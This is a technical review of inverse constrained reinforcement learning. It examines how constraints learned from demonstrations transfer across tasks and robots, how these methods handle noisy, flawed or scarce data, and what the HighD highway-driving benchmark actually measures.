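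According to the survey, this probably saves no work, because recovering the cost $c$ from a corrected reward requires the multiplier, and finding the multiplier means solving the constrained problem. That seems too pessimistic for a hard constraint. Subtracting the corrected reward from the known one gives $\lambda c$, and a budget of zero for $\lambda c$ forbids the same things as a budget of zero for $c$. A soft constraint needs a matching budget, but an engineer could estimate it by adding up the learned cost along the demonstrations.

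Errors in the learned function cause more trouble when it is used as a constraint than as a penalty. Suppose the learner also assigns a cost of 0.1 to the longer route, which is safe. This error hardly matters in a fixed penalty, but with a constraint budget of zero it rules out both routes, and the multiplier grows without bound. The budget has to be loose enough to allow the expert's behaviour and tight enough to exclude the unsafe spot.

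Applying a learned ban to a new task can also be a mistake. If the spot is only muddy and the expert would put up with the mud to gain 2, the expert would take the shorter route under the new rewards. An agent that learned the penalty would do the same, but one that learned the ban would still avoid the spot. Demonstrations of one task fit both explanations. If the expert avoids the spot both when the longer route earns 8 and when it earns 5, any penalty must be at least 5, and a ban becomes the more natural explanation.

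### Moving a constraint to another robot

Anwar and colleagues applied constraints learned from Ant to two other robots. One, called Point, earns reward for going counter-clockwise around a circle of radius 10 centred on the origin. A limit at −3 cuts off about 40% of that circle. The other is an Ant with two of its four legs disabled. Both robots reached the expert's level under the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' own method. The constraints from a plain classifier and from the baseline adapted from imitation learning seem to have forbidden too much.

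*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats these tests with ten seeds and a new method. The new method did slightly better than the one by Anwar and colleagues, and much better in both reward and violations than GACL and VME-ICRL. VME-ICRL appears to be the benchmark's VICRL under another name. If so, the method with the highest reward on Ant in the benchmark learned a constraint that transfers badly. GACL's many violations are also surprising, because the similar baseline in the earlier study prevented every violation but sacrificed reward.

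These experiments do not settle the dispute between the survey and Hugessen and colleagues. The researchers imposed each learned function on the new robots as a constraint, so they compared only the quality of the learned functions. To test the survey's claim, they would have had to use the same learned function both as a fixed penalty and as a constraint, on a task that offers more reward for breaking the limit.

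### One constraint, many tasks

Some rules hold whatever the task is. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that must keep away from the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The paper argues that in such cases an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a softened penalty. Kim and colleagues use the example of a household robot, which should not break plates when making a sandwich or clearing the table.

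For one task, they prove that their game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and, given enough rounds, is about as safe. Because the budget equals the expert's own cost, the expert's policy satisfies every candidate constraint, so the best policy under any of them earns at least as much as the expert. The safety argument needs the true constraint to be among the candidates. If the learner's policies kept breaking the true constraint more than the expert does, that constraint would separate them from the expert, and the game would favour it.

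This guarantee says nothing about other tasks. With demonstrations of a single task, the learned constraint may forbid everything the expert left out. Kim and colleagues therefore give the learner $K$ tasks with different rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$ and one shared cost function:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\;\max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^{k},\,r^{k}-\lambda^{k}c)-J(\pi^{k},\,r^{k}-\lambda^{k}c)\Big].$$

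In each round, the method trains a policy for every task under the current constraint, then revises the constraint using the trajectories from all the tasks. A floor tile that one expert had no reason to cross may lie on another expert's best route, in which case that expert's demonstrations show that the tile is allowed.

The formula has a separate multiplier for each task, so the simplification by Hugessen and colleagues no longer applies unchanged, because one cost function can absorb one multiplier but not ten different ones. For a hard constraint, the difference may be small. If breaking a rule gains 1 in one task and 20 in another, a single penalty above 20 prevents it in both, provided that the cost is exactly zero everywhere else. For a soft constraint, the penalty at which an agent uses exactly its budget depends on how much the violation gains, so no single penalty suits every task.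 Kim and colleagues say the separate scaling is why plain IRL on the pooled demonstrations would not be enough.

How many tasks does the learner need? To pin down the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. On a 7 by 7 grid with four moves, that is 196. Each expert must also be held back by the constraint, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. They consider this too much to ask, and prove a weaker result for new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. Up to a constant, the number of tasks needed is

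$$K\;\sim\;\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate constraints, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the estimate of how much more cost the learner incurs than the expert, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Doubling the length of an episode quadruples the number of tasks, but doubling the number of candidates hardly changes it. The guarantee covers the average over tasks, so the learner may still behave badly on an unusual one.

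### Ten routes through a maze

Kim and colleagues first checked the method on single tasks with Ant. One constraint limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a slanted line. The learner recovered both, but it was given only the relevant input, speed or position, and could choose only linear constraints. This is much easier than the Ant task in the benchmark, where the learner has no such help.

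In the main experiment, Ant has to cross a maze from a starting point on the left to a square in the rightmost column. There are ten such tasks, each with demonstrations. Ant can pass through the walls, but each step spent inside one adds a hidden cost of 1. The learner practises without seeing this cost, so nothing stops it from walking straight to the goal.

After one round of constraint learning, the policies matched the experts in reward and violations on all ten tasks. After more rounds, the learned constraint roughly reproduced the maze's walls. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks.

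Learning ten constraints separately and combining them did not work either, whether Kim and colleagues took the average or the maximum. The maximum was bound to be strict because it keeps every false wall in any of the ten. The minimum, which keeps only the walls common to all ten, looks like a better choice, but they do not report it.

The ten test tasks also supplied the demonstrations, so the reward and violation scores do not measure transfer. The learned map's resemblance to the real maze is the evidence that the constraint would work for an eleventh task. The benchmark's robot tasks provide weaker evidence, since each has only one reward and one set of demonstrations.

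### Learning a penalty and using it as a constraint

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) presents transferable constraint learning (TCL), which uses IRL to learn an overall reward $r$ and splits it into two parts, $r=r_p+r_c$. Here $r_p$ is the task reward and $r_c$ becomes the constraint. Hugessen and colleagues later recommended this approach for transfer, though TCL doesn't give the learner the task reward.

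Many splits are possible, so TCL looks for the task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as it can. It compares the policy $\pi_p$ that pursues only $r_p$ with the policy $\pi$ that pursues the whole reward, and minimises the KL divergence between their choices of action. Whatever $r_p$ cannot explain goes into $r_c$. For a new task with reward $r_p^{\text{new}}$, the agent then solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_p^{\text{new}}(s,a)+\lambda\,\big(r_c(s,a)+\xi\big)\big].$$

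The learned cost of an action is $-r_c$, and $\xi$ is the highest such cost in the demonstrations. With $\xi$ as the limit, small false costs don't rule out any demonstrated action. In the two-route example with a false cost of 0.1 on the longer route, $\xi$ would be 0.1, so that route would still be allowed and the spot would still be forbidden.

Jang and colleagues tested TCL on three simulated tasks: carrying an object on a tray to a goal without tilting the object more than 15°, wiping a surface, and following a wall at a set distance. For the tray task, they gave the learner 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 new set-ups with three types of object. Half of the set-ups had start and goal positions like those in the demonstrations, and the other half had random positions. TCL's success rate in new situations was up to 72% higher than that of the next best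 of five other methods, which included both IRL and constraint-learning algorithms. They also ran the tray and wall tasks on a real robot arm.

This supports the idea that a penalty from IRL can become a useful constraint, but the 72% is a best case, and TCL differs from its competitors in more than the multiplier. The designers also helped separate the task reward from the constraint. In the tray task, they let the reward depend only on the positions of the tray and the goal. This excluded tilt, so any tendency to keep the object level had to end up in the constraint.

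### When the new robot moves differently

Qadri and colleagues proved that an idealised learner recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a tube learned from one robot may be wrong for another. The survey says that the ban in its two-route example does not depend on those responses, but this is too optimistic in general.

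The experiment uses a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance such as wind can push it at up to 0.6 in each direction. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5, and a clumsy version by up to 0.7. If the car is heading straight at the obstacle with the full wind behind it, it moves forward at 1.2. The agile car can reverse out, because 1.5 is more than 1.2, but the clumsy car cannot.

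For each version, Qadri and colleagues collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different start and goal positions, and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm. They computed the true tubes numerically for comparison. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the clumsy car's forbidden region was larger than the agile car's. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places the tasks did not cover. They add that earlier studies often used agile robots, for which the tube is almost the same as the obstacle, so the difference went unnoticed.

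Transferring a learned constraint from a clumsy robot to an agile one causes more trouble than the reverse. At 50 metres from a wall of trees, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop from 24.5 m/s, and one that brakes at 12 m/s² can stop from 34.6 m/s. If the second car inherits the first car's constraint, it needlessly has to stay below 24.5 m/s at that distance. In a tighter space, the constraint might leave it no permitted path.

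A constraint learned from an agile robot can be transferred to a clumsy one without loss if the clumsy robot trains a new policy under it. Qadri and colleagues show this for an expert so agile that its tube is just the obstacle. They say a constraint transferred from a moderately agile expert would make the clumsy robot too cautious, but that does not seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume that the clumsy robot's tube contains the moderately agile robot's. Any safe plan for the clumsy robot stays outside its own tube, and therefore outside the smaller one, so the transferred constraint rules out no safe plan.

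Training a new policy is essential here, because the constraint would not work as an alarm that triggers the brakes at the edge of the forbidden region. At 30 m/s, an alarm learned from the car with good brakes would go off 37.5 metres from the trees, but the other car needs 75 metres to stop.

The earlier robot tests moved the constraint from a healthy Ant to one with two disabled legs. This is the easy direction, because the disabled Ant is presumably clumsier. A harder test would learn the constraint from the disabled Ant and measure how much reward the healthy one loses by following it.

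Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only what every constraint forbids. But when one robot's tube lies inside all the others, the result is the tube of the most agile robot. Demonstrations from that robot alone would have worked as well, at least with a perfect learner. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics, as IRL researchers often do with rewards.

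### Barrier functions

Control engineers often want the tube rather than the obstacle, because it shows when a robot has to act. One of their tools is the control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is positive where the robot can still stay safe. A controller may do anything that keeps

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\kappa\,h ,$$

so $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling as it reaches zero. For a car at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, a suitable function is $h=d-v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after an emergency stop.

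With $b=6$, $\kappa=0.5$ and a speed of 30 m/s, the rule lets the car accelerate when it is 200 metres from the wall. At 100 metres it requires braking at 3.5 m/s², and at 75 metres full braking at 6 m/s². A plain ban on the tube would let the car keep its speed until 75 metres and then require full braking.

Some control researchers learn barrier functions from expert demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues point out that these methods need a known or learned model of the dynamics, while ICRL methods like those in the benchmark do not. The model is an advantage for transfer between robots. The car's barrier function represents the brakes as a separate number, $b$, so an engineer who fits better brakes can change $b$ from 6 to 12 and keep the rest, whereas a neural network trained on demonstrations from the old car has no such number to change.

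## What happens with flawed, scarce or mixed demonstrations and noisy environments?

The benchmark's standard tests use many demonstrations, all from agents under the same hidden limit, and exclude any that break it. In the robot tasks, the same action in the same state always has the same result. Recordings of real experts can lack any of these properties, and researchers have mostly studied these problems one at a time.

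### Experts who break the limit

Liu and colleagues mixed random actions into the expert's behaviour to produce three sets of demonstrations, in which 20%, 50% and 80% of the trajectories contained constraint violations. On Half-Cheetah, the learners violated the constraint more often and earned lower feasible reward as this percentage rose. GACL and BC2L, the two methods that train a plain classifier, were affected most. MECL, the maximum-entropy method, was the most robust, although it also did much worse at 80%.

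Liu and colleagues give no reason for MECL's lead, but the training rules may explain it. In GACL and BC2L, the feasibility $\phi$ of a place settles near the expert's share of all visits to it, which is zero for a forbidden place that the expert never enters. If the expert accidentally spends 2% of its steps in a forbidden place and the policy spends all its steps there, $\phi$ is about 0.02 and GACL's penalty of $-\log\phi$ is 3.9. Once the policy cuts its visits to 2%, $\phi$ rises to 0.5 and the penalty falls to 0.69, so the forbidden place may become attractive again.

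MECL stops lowering $\phi$ once the policy visits a place no more often than the expert, so its policy should break the limit about as often as the expert did, which at 80% is already very often. This pattern did not hold when Hugessen and colleagues ran MECL on Half-Cheetah with the same three percentages, where its violation rate stayed near zero.

The percentages also don't measure how flawed the demonstrations are. A 1,000-step trajectory counts as violating whether the robot spends one step past the line or nearly all of them, so the share of forbidden steps in the 80% set could in principle be anything from 0.08% to 80%.

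Random errors are probably easier for a learner to handle than an expert's bad habits. A random error seldom earns extra reward, and successive errors push the robot in different directions. An expert who habitually breaks a rule does so where it increases reward, like a driver who speeds every morning on the same empty road, so the demonstrations look as the learner would expect if there were no rule.

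In the two-bridge example, the forbidden lower bridge again earns 3, the upper bridge 2 and the detour 0, with $\beta=1$. Suppose nine of ten demonstrations cross the upper bridge and one crosses the lower. Under the strict model, these demonstrations have zero probability if the lower bridge is forbidden. Now suppose a more forgiving model assumes that experts ignore the constraint on 10% of trips. Under that model, the demonstrations are about 3,000 times as probable if the lower bridge is forbidden as if it is allowed. But if eight demonstrations cross the lower bridge and two cross the upper, they are about ten million times as probable if the lower bridge is allowed, so an expert who usually crosses a forbidden bridge would be mistaken for one who is allowed to cross it.

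Liu and colleagues suggest a similar idea for future work, a soft constraint that experts follow only with a certain probability. Their benchmark does not test demonstrators who habitually violate constraints.

### Mistaking luck for choice

When chance affects the result of an action, a trajectory shows both what the expert chose and what happened next. A learner that doesn't separate the two can infer constraints that don't exist.

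Suppose an expert can take a safe route worth 2 or wait for a ferry, which is worth 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The ferry runs 10% of the time, so it is worth 1 on average, and a sensible expert takes the safe route. A simple extension of the maximum-entropy model weights each trajectory by its reward and by the chance of the events in it:

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\; e^{r(\tau)}\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

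The lucky ferry trip has a weight of $0.1\times e^{10}\approx 2{,}203$, while the safe route has a weight of 7.4. The model therefore assigns a 99.7% probability to the expert taking the ferry, as if the expert could decide whether it runs. When every demonstration takes the safe route, the learner infers that the ferry is forbidden.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extend constraint inference to such cases in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*. They use maximum causal entropy, which lets the expert choose actions but not their results:

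$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here, reward affects only the policy $\pi$, which compares actions by their average results. In the example, the expert now chooses the ferry 27% of the time. A single trip along the safe route makes a ban on the ferry 1.4 times as likely as before, compared with about 300 times under the simpler model.

Bad luck can also hide a real constraint. If the wind blows a careful cyclist into a canal, a learner that permits every demonstrated state will permit the canal. If cyclists keep two metres from the edge because of the wind, the learner may forbid that whole two-metre strip, although the cyclists only want to avoid the water.

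### Tests with noise

Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' state at every step, at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods generally coped until the noise reached a threshold, for example 0.1. That threshold is plausible for Half-Cheetah if these figures are standard deviations. Over 1,000 steps, independent position errors of 0.1 add up to a typical drift of 3.2, about the distance from the start to the limit at −3, while errors of 0.01 add up to only 0.3.

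With a moderate amount of noise, MECL and BC2L broke the limit less often, which Liu and colleagues attribute to stricter learned constraints. Stricter constraints are not necessarily more accurate, because a limit at −1 instead of −3 would also lead to fewer violations.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that more noise did not always worsen results. They attribute this to the learner detecting large noise more easily and becoming more sensitive to the risk. They argue that human experts often avoid risk, so a learner that limits only its average cost cannot reproduce the experts' behavior.

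Their method, UAICRL, can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst cases. Suppose a route costs 20 on 5% of trips and nothing on the rest. Its average cost is 1, so a limit of 2 on the average allows the route. The worst quarter of trips has an average cost of 4, so a limit of 2 on that quarter's average rules the route out. To apply a CVaR limit, UAICRL predicts the whole distribution of future costs.

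To test this part alone, Xu and Liu gave the agents the true constraint. On a noisy Half-Cheetah, limiting the worst quarter usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average, but sometimes made the robot too cautious to earn much reward. In a grid world, the agent trained with PPO-Lagrange passed close to the forbidden cells, while theirs went around them at a greater distance.

For the full method, with the constraint hidden, they used three grids where a random action sometimes replaced the agent's own. The violation rates, in percent, were:

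| Method | Grid 1, 1% random | Grid 2, 1% random | Grid 3, 1% random | Grid 1, 0.1% random | Grid 2, 0.1% random | Grid 3, 0.1% random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BC2L | 33 | 19 | 58 | 29 | 27 | 52 |
| GACL | 43 | 29 | 78 | 67 | 11 | 84 |
| MECL | 53 | 33 | 63 | 36 | 27 | 73 |
| VICRL | 35 | 33 | 45 | 19 | 28 | 53 |
| UAICRL | 13 | 9 | 34 | 9 | 7 | 38 |

UAICRL had the fewest violations in every column and the highest feasible reward in five of the six. Most violations must come from a wrong constraint or a poorly trained policy rather than from random actions. On a 20-step trip, the chance of at least one random action is 18% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. Cutting the rate to a tenth should have removed most of the violations that random actions caused, but the average violation rate over all methods and grids fell only from 39% to 37%. UAICRL's lead was about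 as large at the lower rate, so its handling of randomness is probably not the main reason for that lead.

### Training in the wrong environment

In these noise tests, the learner trains in the same noisy environment in which it is scored. In practice, a simulator may be wrong about how the world responds. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) reports that a mismatch between the training environment and the one where the agent will act can make the inferred constraint unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

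Suppose the simulator assumes dry roads, on which a car brakes at 6 m/s², but the car later drives on wet roads, where it brakes at only 3 m/s². At 30 m/s, its stopping distance doubles from 75 to 150 metres. An engineer with a good simulator of wet roads could train a new policy under the old constraint. Without one, the policy has to handle roads it was not trained on.

Xu and Liu's algorithm, AR-ICRL, trains the agent against an opponent whose interference represents possible errors in the simulator. The agent learns a policy that stays safe despite this interference, and the algorithm then adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations. Xu and Liu tested AR-ICRL in discrete and continuous environments and concluded that robust constraints matter in both.

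The strength of the opponent may affect what the learner infers. An agent that expects very poor brakes keeps a long gap from the car ahead even without a rule requiring it. If the demonstrations show the same long gap, a learner with a strong opponent may infer no constraint, while a learner with a weak opponent infers one. The two learners then behave differently once the opponent is removed.

For the related problem of learning rewards, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper bound on how much performance a learner loses when its environment differs from the expert's. The bound depends on the $\ell_1$ distance between the two sets of transition probabilities, which is the sum of their absolute differences. If braking stops a car in time with probability 0.95 in one environment and 0.75 in the other,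 the distance for that action is $|0.95-0.75|+|0.05-0.25|=0.4$. The bound limits only the loss of average reward, and a learner with a small loss can still seriously violate a constraint.

### Too few demonstrations

A short recording leaves much of the environment unvisited. To keep track of which constraints remain possible, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability for each constraint instead of choosing one. Their method can use parts of trajectories and individual state-action pairs, so a recording with gaps is still useful. They also say it can learn from suboptimal demonstrations, which earn less reward than they could.

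The other half of UAICRL deals with the same problem. Xu and Liu switch off random parts of the constraint network to get $M$ slightly different versions of it, and measure how much the versions disagree about a trajectory:

$$H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big]-\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m].$$

Here $p_m$ is version $m$'s estimated probability that the trajectory is feasible, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. If every version gives 0.5, the result is 0, because all the versions are equally uncertain. If half give 0.01 and half give 0.99, the average is still 0.5 but the result is 0.64, because the data have not determined which estimate is right.

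To reduce this uncertainty, UAICRL trains one generator to produce trajectories that end where the expert's did, and another to do the same for the learner's policy. It adds both kinds to the training set with the matching labels. In a grid world, the extra trajectories removed some unnecessary forbidden cells that MECL had added. However, the generated "expert" trajectories are labeled "feasible" even though no expert took them. If one passes through a forbidden cell, the learner gets false evidence that the cell is safe.

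*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian et al., 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level. With that level of confidence, the constraint it returns is at least as strict as the true one. The method also indicates when there are too few demonstrations, so the user can collect more.

If every expert respects the limit, a learner can easily guarantee strictness by forbidding everything that no expert did. It is harder to leave enough freedom for the task, and Ganapathi Subramanian et al. also want the policy to reach a desired level of performance. Suppose drivers must keep a gap of at least 20 metres, and the smallest gap on each journey is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40 metres. The smallest gap in $n$ journeys then averages $20+20/(n+1)$ metres, which is 30 after one journey, 24 after four and 21 after nineteen.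 A limit set at any of these gaps is safe, but a car that needs to follow at 22 metres can't do so until the user has data from about nine journeys.

Active constraint learning, in which the learner or its user decides which demonstrations to request next, could save much of this effort. If the user asks one driver to follow the car ahead as closely as is safe, a single journey could reveal the 20-metre limit, whereas another eighteen ordinary journeys would only bring the estimate close to it.

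### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, since collecting more data may be impossible or the robot may be too dangerous to run in its environment. Zhang and colleagues describe ICSDICE, the 2024 method by Quan and colleagues, as the main earlier offline method. It uses recordings from other policies alongside the expert's and looks for a mix of behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert did. Since the expert passed up that reward, the behaviour probably breaks the constraint.

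ICSDICE does not explore during training, but someone had to run the other policies to record them, and those policies might not have been safe. Zhang and colleagues' own method, CF-KKT, does not need such recordings to learn the constraint. It uses only the expert's recordings, a model of the robot's movement fitted to them, and invented variations that would earn more reward.

For each of 256 short stretches of demonstration, CF-KKT tries 64 variations of 24 steps each. On the robots, the random changes to the controls are so large that more than 60% of the altered values hit the control's upper or lower limit. The movement model was trained only on the expert's controls, so these variations are well outside its training data.

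Zhang and colleagues checked the selected variations against the true constraint and found that 92% to 100% of them, depending on the robot, entered the forbidden region at some point. On Half-Cheetah, none were in the region on the first step but 83% were on the last, because a change of control takes time to affect position. These figures rely on the model's predictions of where the robot would go, which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't give the rate for rejected variations. If those entered the forbidden region just as often, the reward test would add little.

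CF-KKT combines the variations with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which tie the constraint to places where the expert stopped short of more reward. To see what each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a separate set of recorded steps each version allowed:

| Task | Truly allowed | Variations only | KKT part only | CF-KKT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
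| Ant with limited joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah with the line at −3 | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With the variations alone, the learner has no examples of what is allowed, so it forbids everything. The KKT part uses only the expert's own steps and usually allows too much. CF-KKT is closer to the truth on average, but errs towards forbidding too much on every task.

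A method can learn the right amount of cost but assign it to the wrong steps, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often the learned cost ranks a forbidden step above an allowed one. Guessing would give 50%. CF-KKT reached 99% on Half-Cheetah but only 62% on the Ant with limited joint speeds and 60% on the Hopper. Yet the policy for that Ant broke the limit in just 15 of 1,000 steps. The learned cost can hardly explain this by itself. The expert's recordings, which also go into training the policy, probably account for much of it.

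The claim to need no unsafe data also applies only to learning the constraint. To train the robots' policies, Zhang and colleagues still used the 200,000 steps from weaker policies, after removing those that the learned constraint forbade. They used this data to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair. The mazes are better evidence for the claim, because a planner and a simple controller used the learned map without any such recordings. In the mazes, CF-KKT violated the constraint in 4% to 9% of time steps, and ICSDICE in 14% to 21%.

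Zhang and colleagues also ran the KKT part alone on the benchmark's version of Half-Cheetah. The KKT part had fewer violations and higher feasible reward than MECL and BC2L, and was comparable to GACL, even though those three methods could collect extra data from the simulator while learning the constraint.

### Experts with different limits

Suppose lorry drivers keep a gap of 50 metres and car drivers 25. A learner that treats them as one expert must allow everything any of them does, so it infers a minimum gap of 25 metres for everyone and lets lorries follow too closely. Pooling demonstrations can also hide constraints altogether. If one group of robots must stay out of the left half of a room and another out of the right half, their demonstrations together cover the whole room, so the learner infers that neither half is forbidden.

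When the recordings show which vehicles are lorries, an engineer can simply split them. Multi-modal ICRL, a method from 2023, is for recordings without such labels. It sorts the demonstrations into types of agent and infers a separate constraint for each. The sorting favours groups whose members behave alike, while behaviour across the whole collection stays varied. In symbols, it looks for a large value of

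$$H(\tau)-H(\tau\mid k),$$

where $k$ is the type of agent, $H(\tau)$ is the variety of all the trajectories and $H(\tau\mid k)$ is the average variety within a type. Suppose half the experts always go left around an obstacle and half always go right. The variety of the whole collection is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Sorting by direction leaves no variety within either group, so the difference is 0.69. Sorting at random leaves 0.69 in each, so the difference is 0.

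In grid-world tests, multi-modal ICRL did well even with three types of agent, while most competing methods earned little reward and often broke the limits. Those agent types differ only in their constraints, which makes them easier to sort. Real drivers also differ in their destinations. A learner that sorted drivers by destination could form groups that look just as consistent but each contain both lorries and cars, and it would again infer the looser limit.

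Sorting demonstrations by type also leaves less data for each type. A thousand demonstrations split evenly among ten types leave only a hundred for each. The table of methods in Liu and colleagues' survey lists several that can work with partial coverage of the environment, but they all assume a single agent. Every multi-agent method in the table assumes full coverage, and multi-modal ICRL also assumes a deterministic environment. A highway recording combines all of these difficulties because it includes many kinds of driver, some of them speeding, in traffic that none of them controls.

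## What do the highway driving tests measure?

The benchmark's two driving tasks use HighD, a dataset of vehicle trajectories recorded by drone above German motorways. These tasks most closely resemble the benchmark's motivating example, a driver who follows unwritten limits on speed and on distance from other vehicles.

### How the recordings become a test

Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. Each episode starts with a randomly chosen scenario, in which the learner controls one car, called the ego car. The learner has to reach a destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. At each step it receives 76 numbers, such as the ego car's speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. These describe only the car and its surroundings, as the sensors of a real self-driving car would.

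All other vehicles follow their recorded paths, whatever the ego car does. Suppose the ego car and a car 30 metres behind it are both travelling at 35 m/s. If the ego car slows to 30 m/s, a human driver behind would brake or change lanes, but the replayed car keeps going at 35 m/s and hits the ego car six seconds later. A learner can therefore be penalised for being cautious. The replay also can't show whether other drivers would make room for the ego car, which matters a great deal when merging.

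Liu and colleagues call the environment stochastic because human drivers vary and each episode samples a different piece of traffic. Within a scenario, though, the recorded cars behave the same way every time. The randomness comes from which scenario is chosen, and the learner can't tell in advance what the cars will do.

### Whose limits does the learner infer?

The traffic comes from human drivers, but Liu and colleagues chose the hidden limits: a speed of at most 40 m/s (144 km/h) in one task, and a distance of at least 20 metres from other cars in the other. An informed agent trained on those limits produces the demonstrations. The ego car's starting speed comes from the person who originally drove it, but the learner studies none of that person's driving.

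A high score on the highway driving tests shows that a method has found a number the designers picked, but the published descriptions make this unclear. In the driving section of their paper, Liu and colleagues write of constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories, although they explain earlier in the paper why they could not use real drivers as experts. In their later survey, they say the aim is to find out whether an agent can infer the constraints that human drivers follow. Someone who had read only the survey might take a high score as evidence that a method had learned how German motorists drive.

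Real driving limits are hard to write down because they depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues mention that people keep further away from lorries and drive more slowly on crowded roads. Neither hidden limit in these tests changes with the type of vehicle or the amount of traffic.

Ganapathi Subramanian et al. use a lane change to illustrate a less rigid kind of constraint, in which the feasibility of a manoeuvre is the fraction of people who would judge it safe. For example, 95% of people might accept a gap of 60 metres, 60% a gap of 30 metres and 10% a gap of 15 metres. The benchmark's distance task instead treats a gap as either acceptable or not, with the cutoff at 20 metres.

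### Why the limits are so lenient

At 30 m/s, which is about the average speed in HighD, a car covers 20 metres in two-thirds of a second. The usual advice is to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 60 metres at that speed. A learner could therefore satisfy the hidden 20-metre limit while tailgating.

Liu and colleagues tried gaps of 40 and 60 metres and rejected both because even the informed agent drove badly. It often left the road to keep its distance from the other cars. The hidden constraint covered only the gap, so the agent could satisfy it by driving onto the verge.

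They also tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s (108 and 126 km/h), which are closer to the legal limits in most countries. But the ego car starts at a speed taken from the recording, which in many scenarios is already above 35 m/s. A violation at any step counts against the whole episode, so those episodes had failed before the learner took any action.

This difficulty comes from how the benchmark counts violations. A car that starts at 38 m/s and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², slows to 35 m/s in 1.5 seconds. If the designers had allowed every car five seconds to slow down before counting violations, they could have tested the stricter 35 m/s limit. The demonstrations would have needed the same allowance, because the designers normally discard any episode that contains a violation, so a learner never sees an expert slow down from an illegal speed.

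### Scores on the two tasks

The violation rates, in percent of test episodes, and the feasible rewards were:

| Method | Speed: violations | Speed: reward | Distance: violations | Distance: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GACL | 14 | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19 | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
| BC2L | 33 | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33 | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
| MECL | 31 | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41 | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| VICRL | 24 | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31 | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

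GACL broke the limits least often, but it drove very poorly. Liu and colleagues report that it left the road much more often than the other methods, and they attribute its low reward to this. A car that soon leaves the road also has little time to break a speed limit. GACL's rewards vary much less than the others', so probably nearly all its trips went badly, while the other methods had a mix of good and bad trips.

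Among the other three methods, VICRL had the fewest violations on both tasks. The three methods' rewards are too close to rank. On the speed task they differ by less than 2 points, with spreads of more than 11, and Liu and colleagues' test found no significant difference between VICRL and either of the others. Each driving result also comes from only three random seeds, compared with five for the robot tasks, because one driving run took 10 to 12 hours.

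Liu and colleagues found that none of the methods reliably avoided collisions, especially with the distance limit. A car that always stayed 20 metres from every other vehicle could not hit one, but the learner must sometimes have come too close itself. At other times, a replayed car may have driven into it, which even perfect knowledge of the limit might not have prevented.

Collisions on the speed task are even weaker evidence about inference. Avoiding other cars is part of the known task, so a learner that crashes at 38 m/s has failed at driving, not at finding the hidden limit. Liu and colleagues plot the informed agent's performance beside the learners' and conclude that the learners could improve a lot.

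If feasible reward includes only the reward earned before the first violation, a car that speeds and then crashes can score better than one that crashes at a legal speed.

### Both limits at once

Liu and colleagues also tested the two limits together, using demonstrations from an agent that knew and respected both. The learners broke each limit about as often as when it was the only one, but they earned much less reward.

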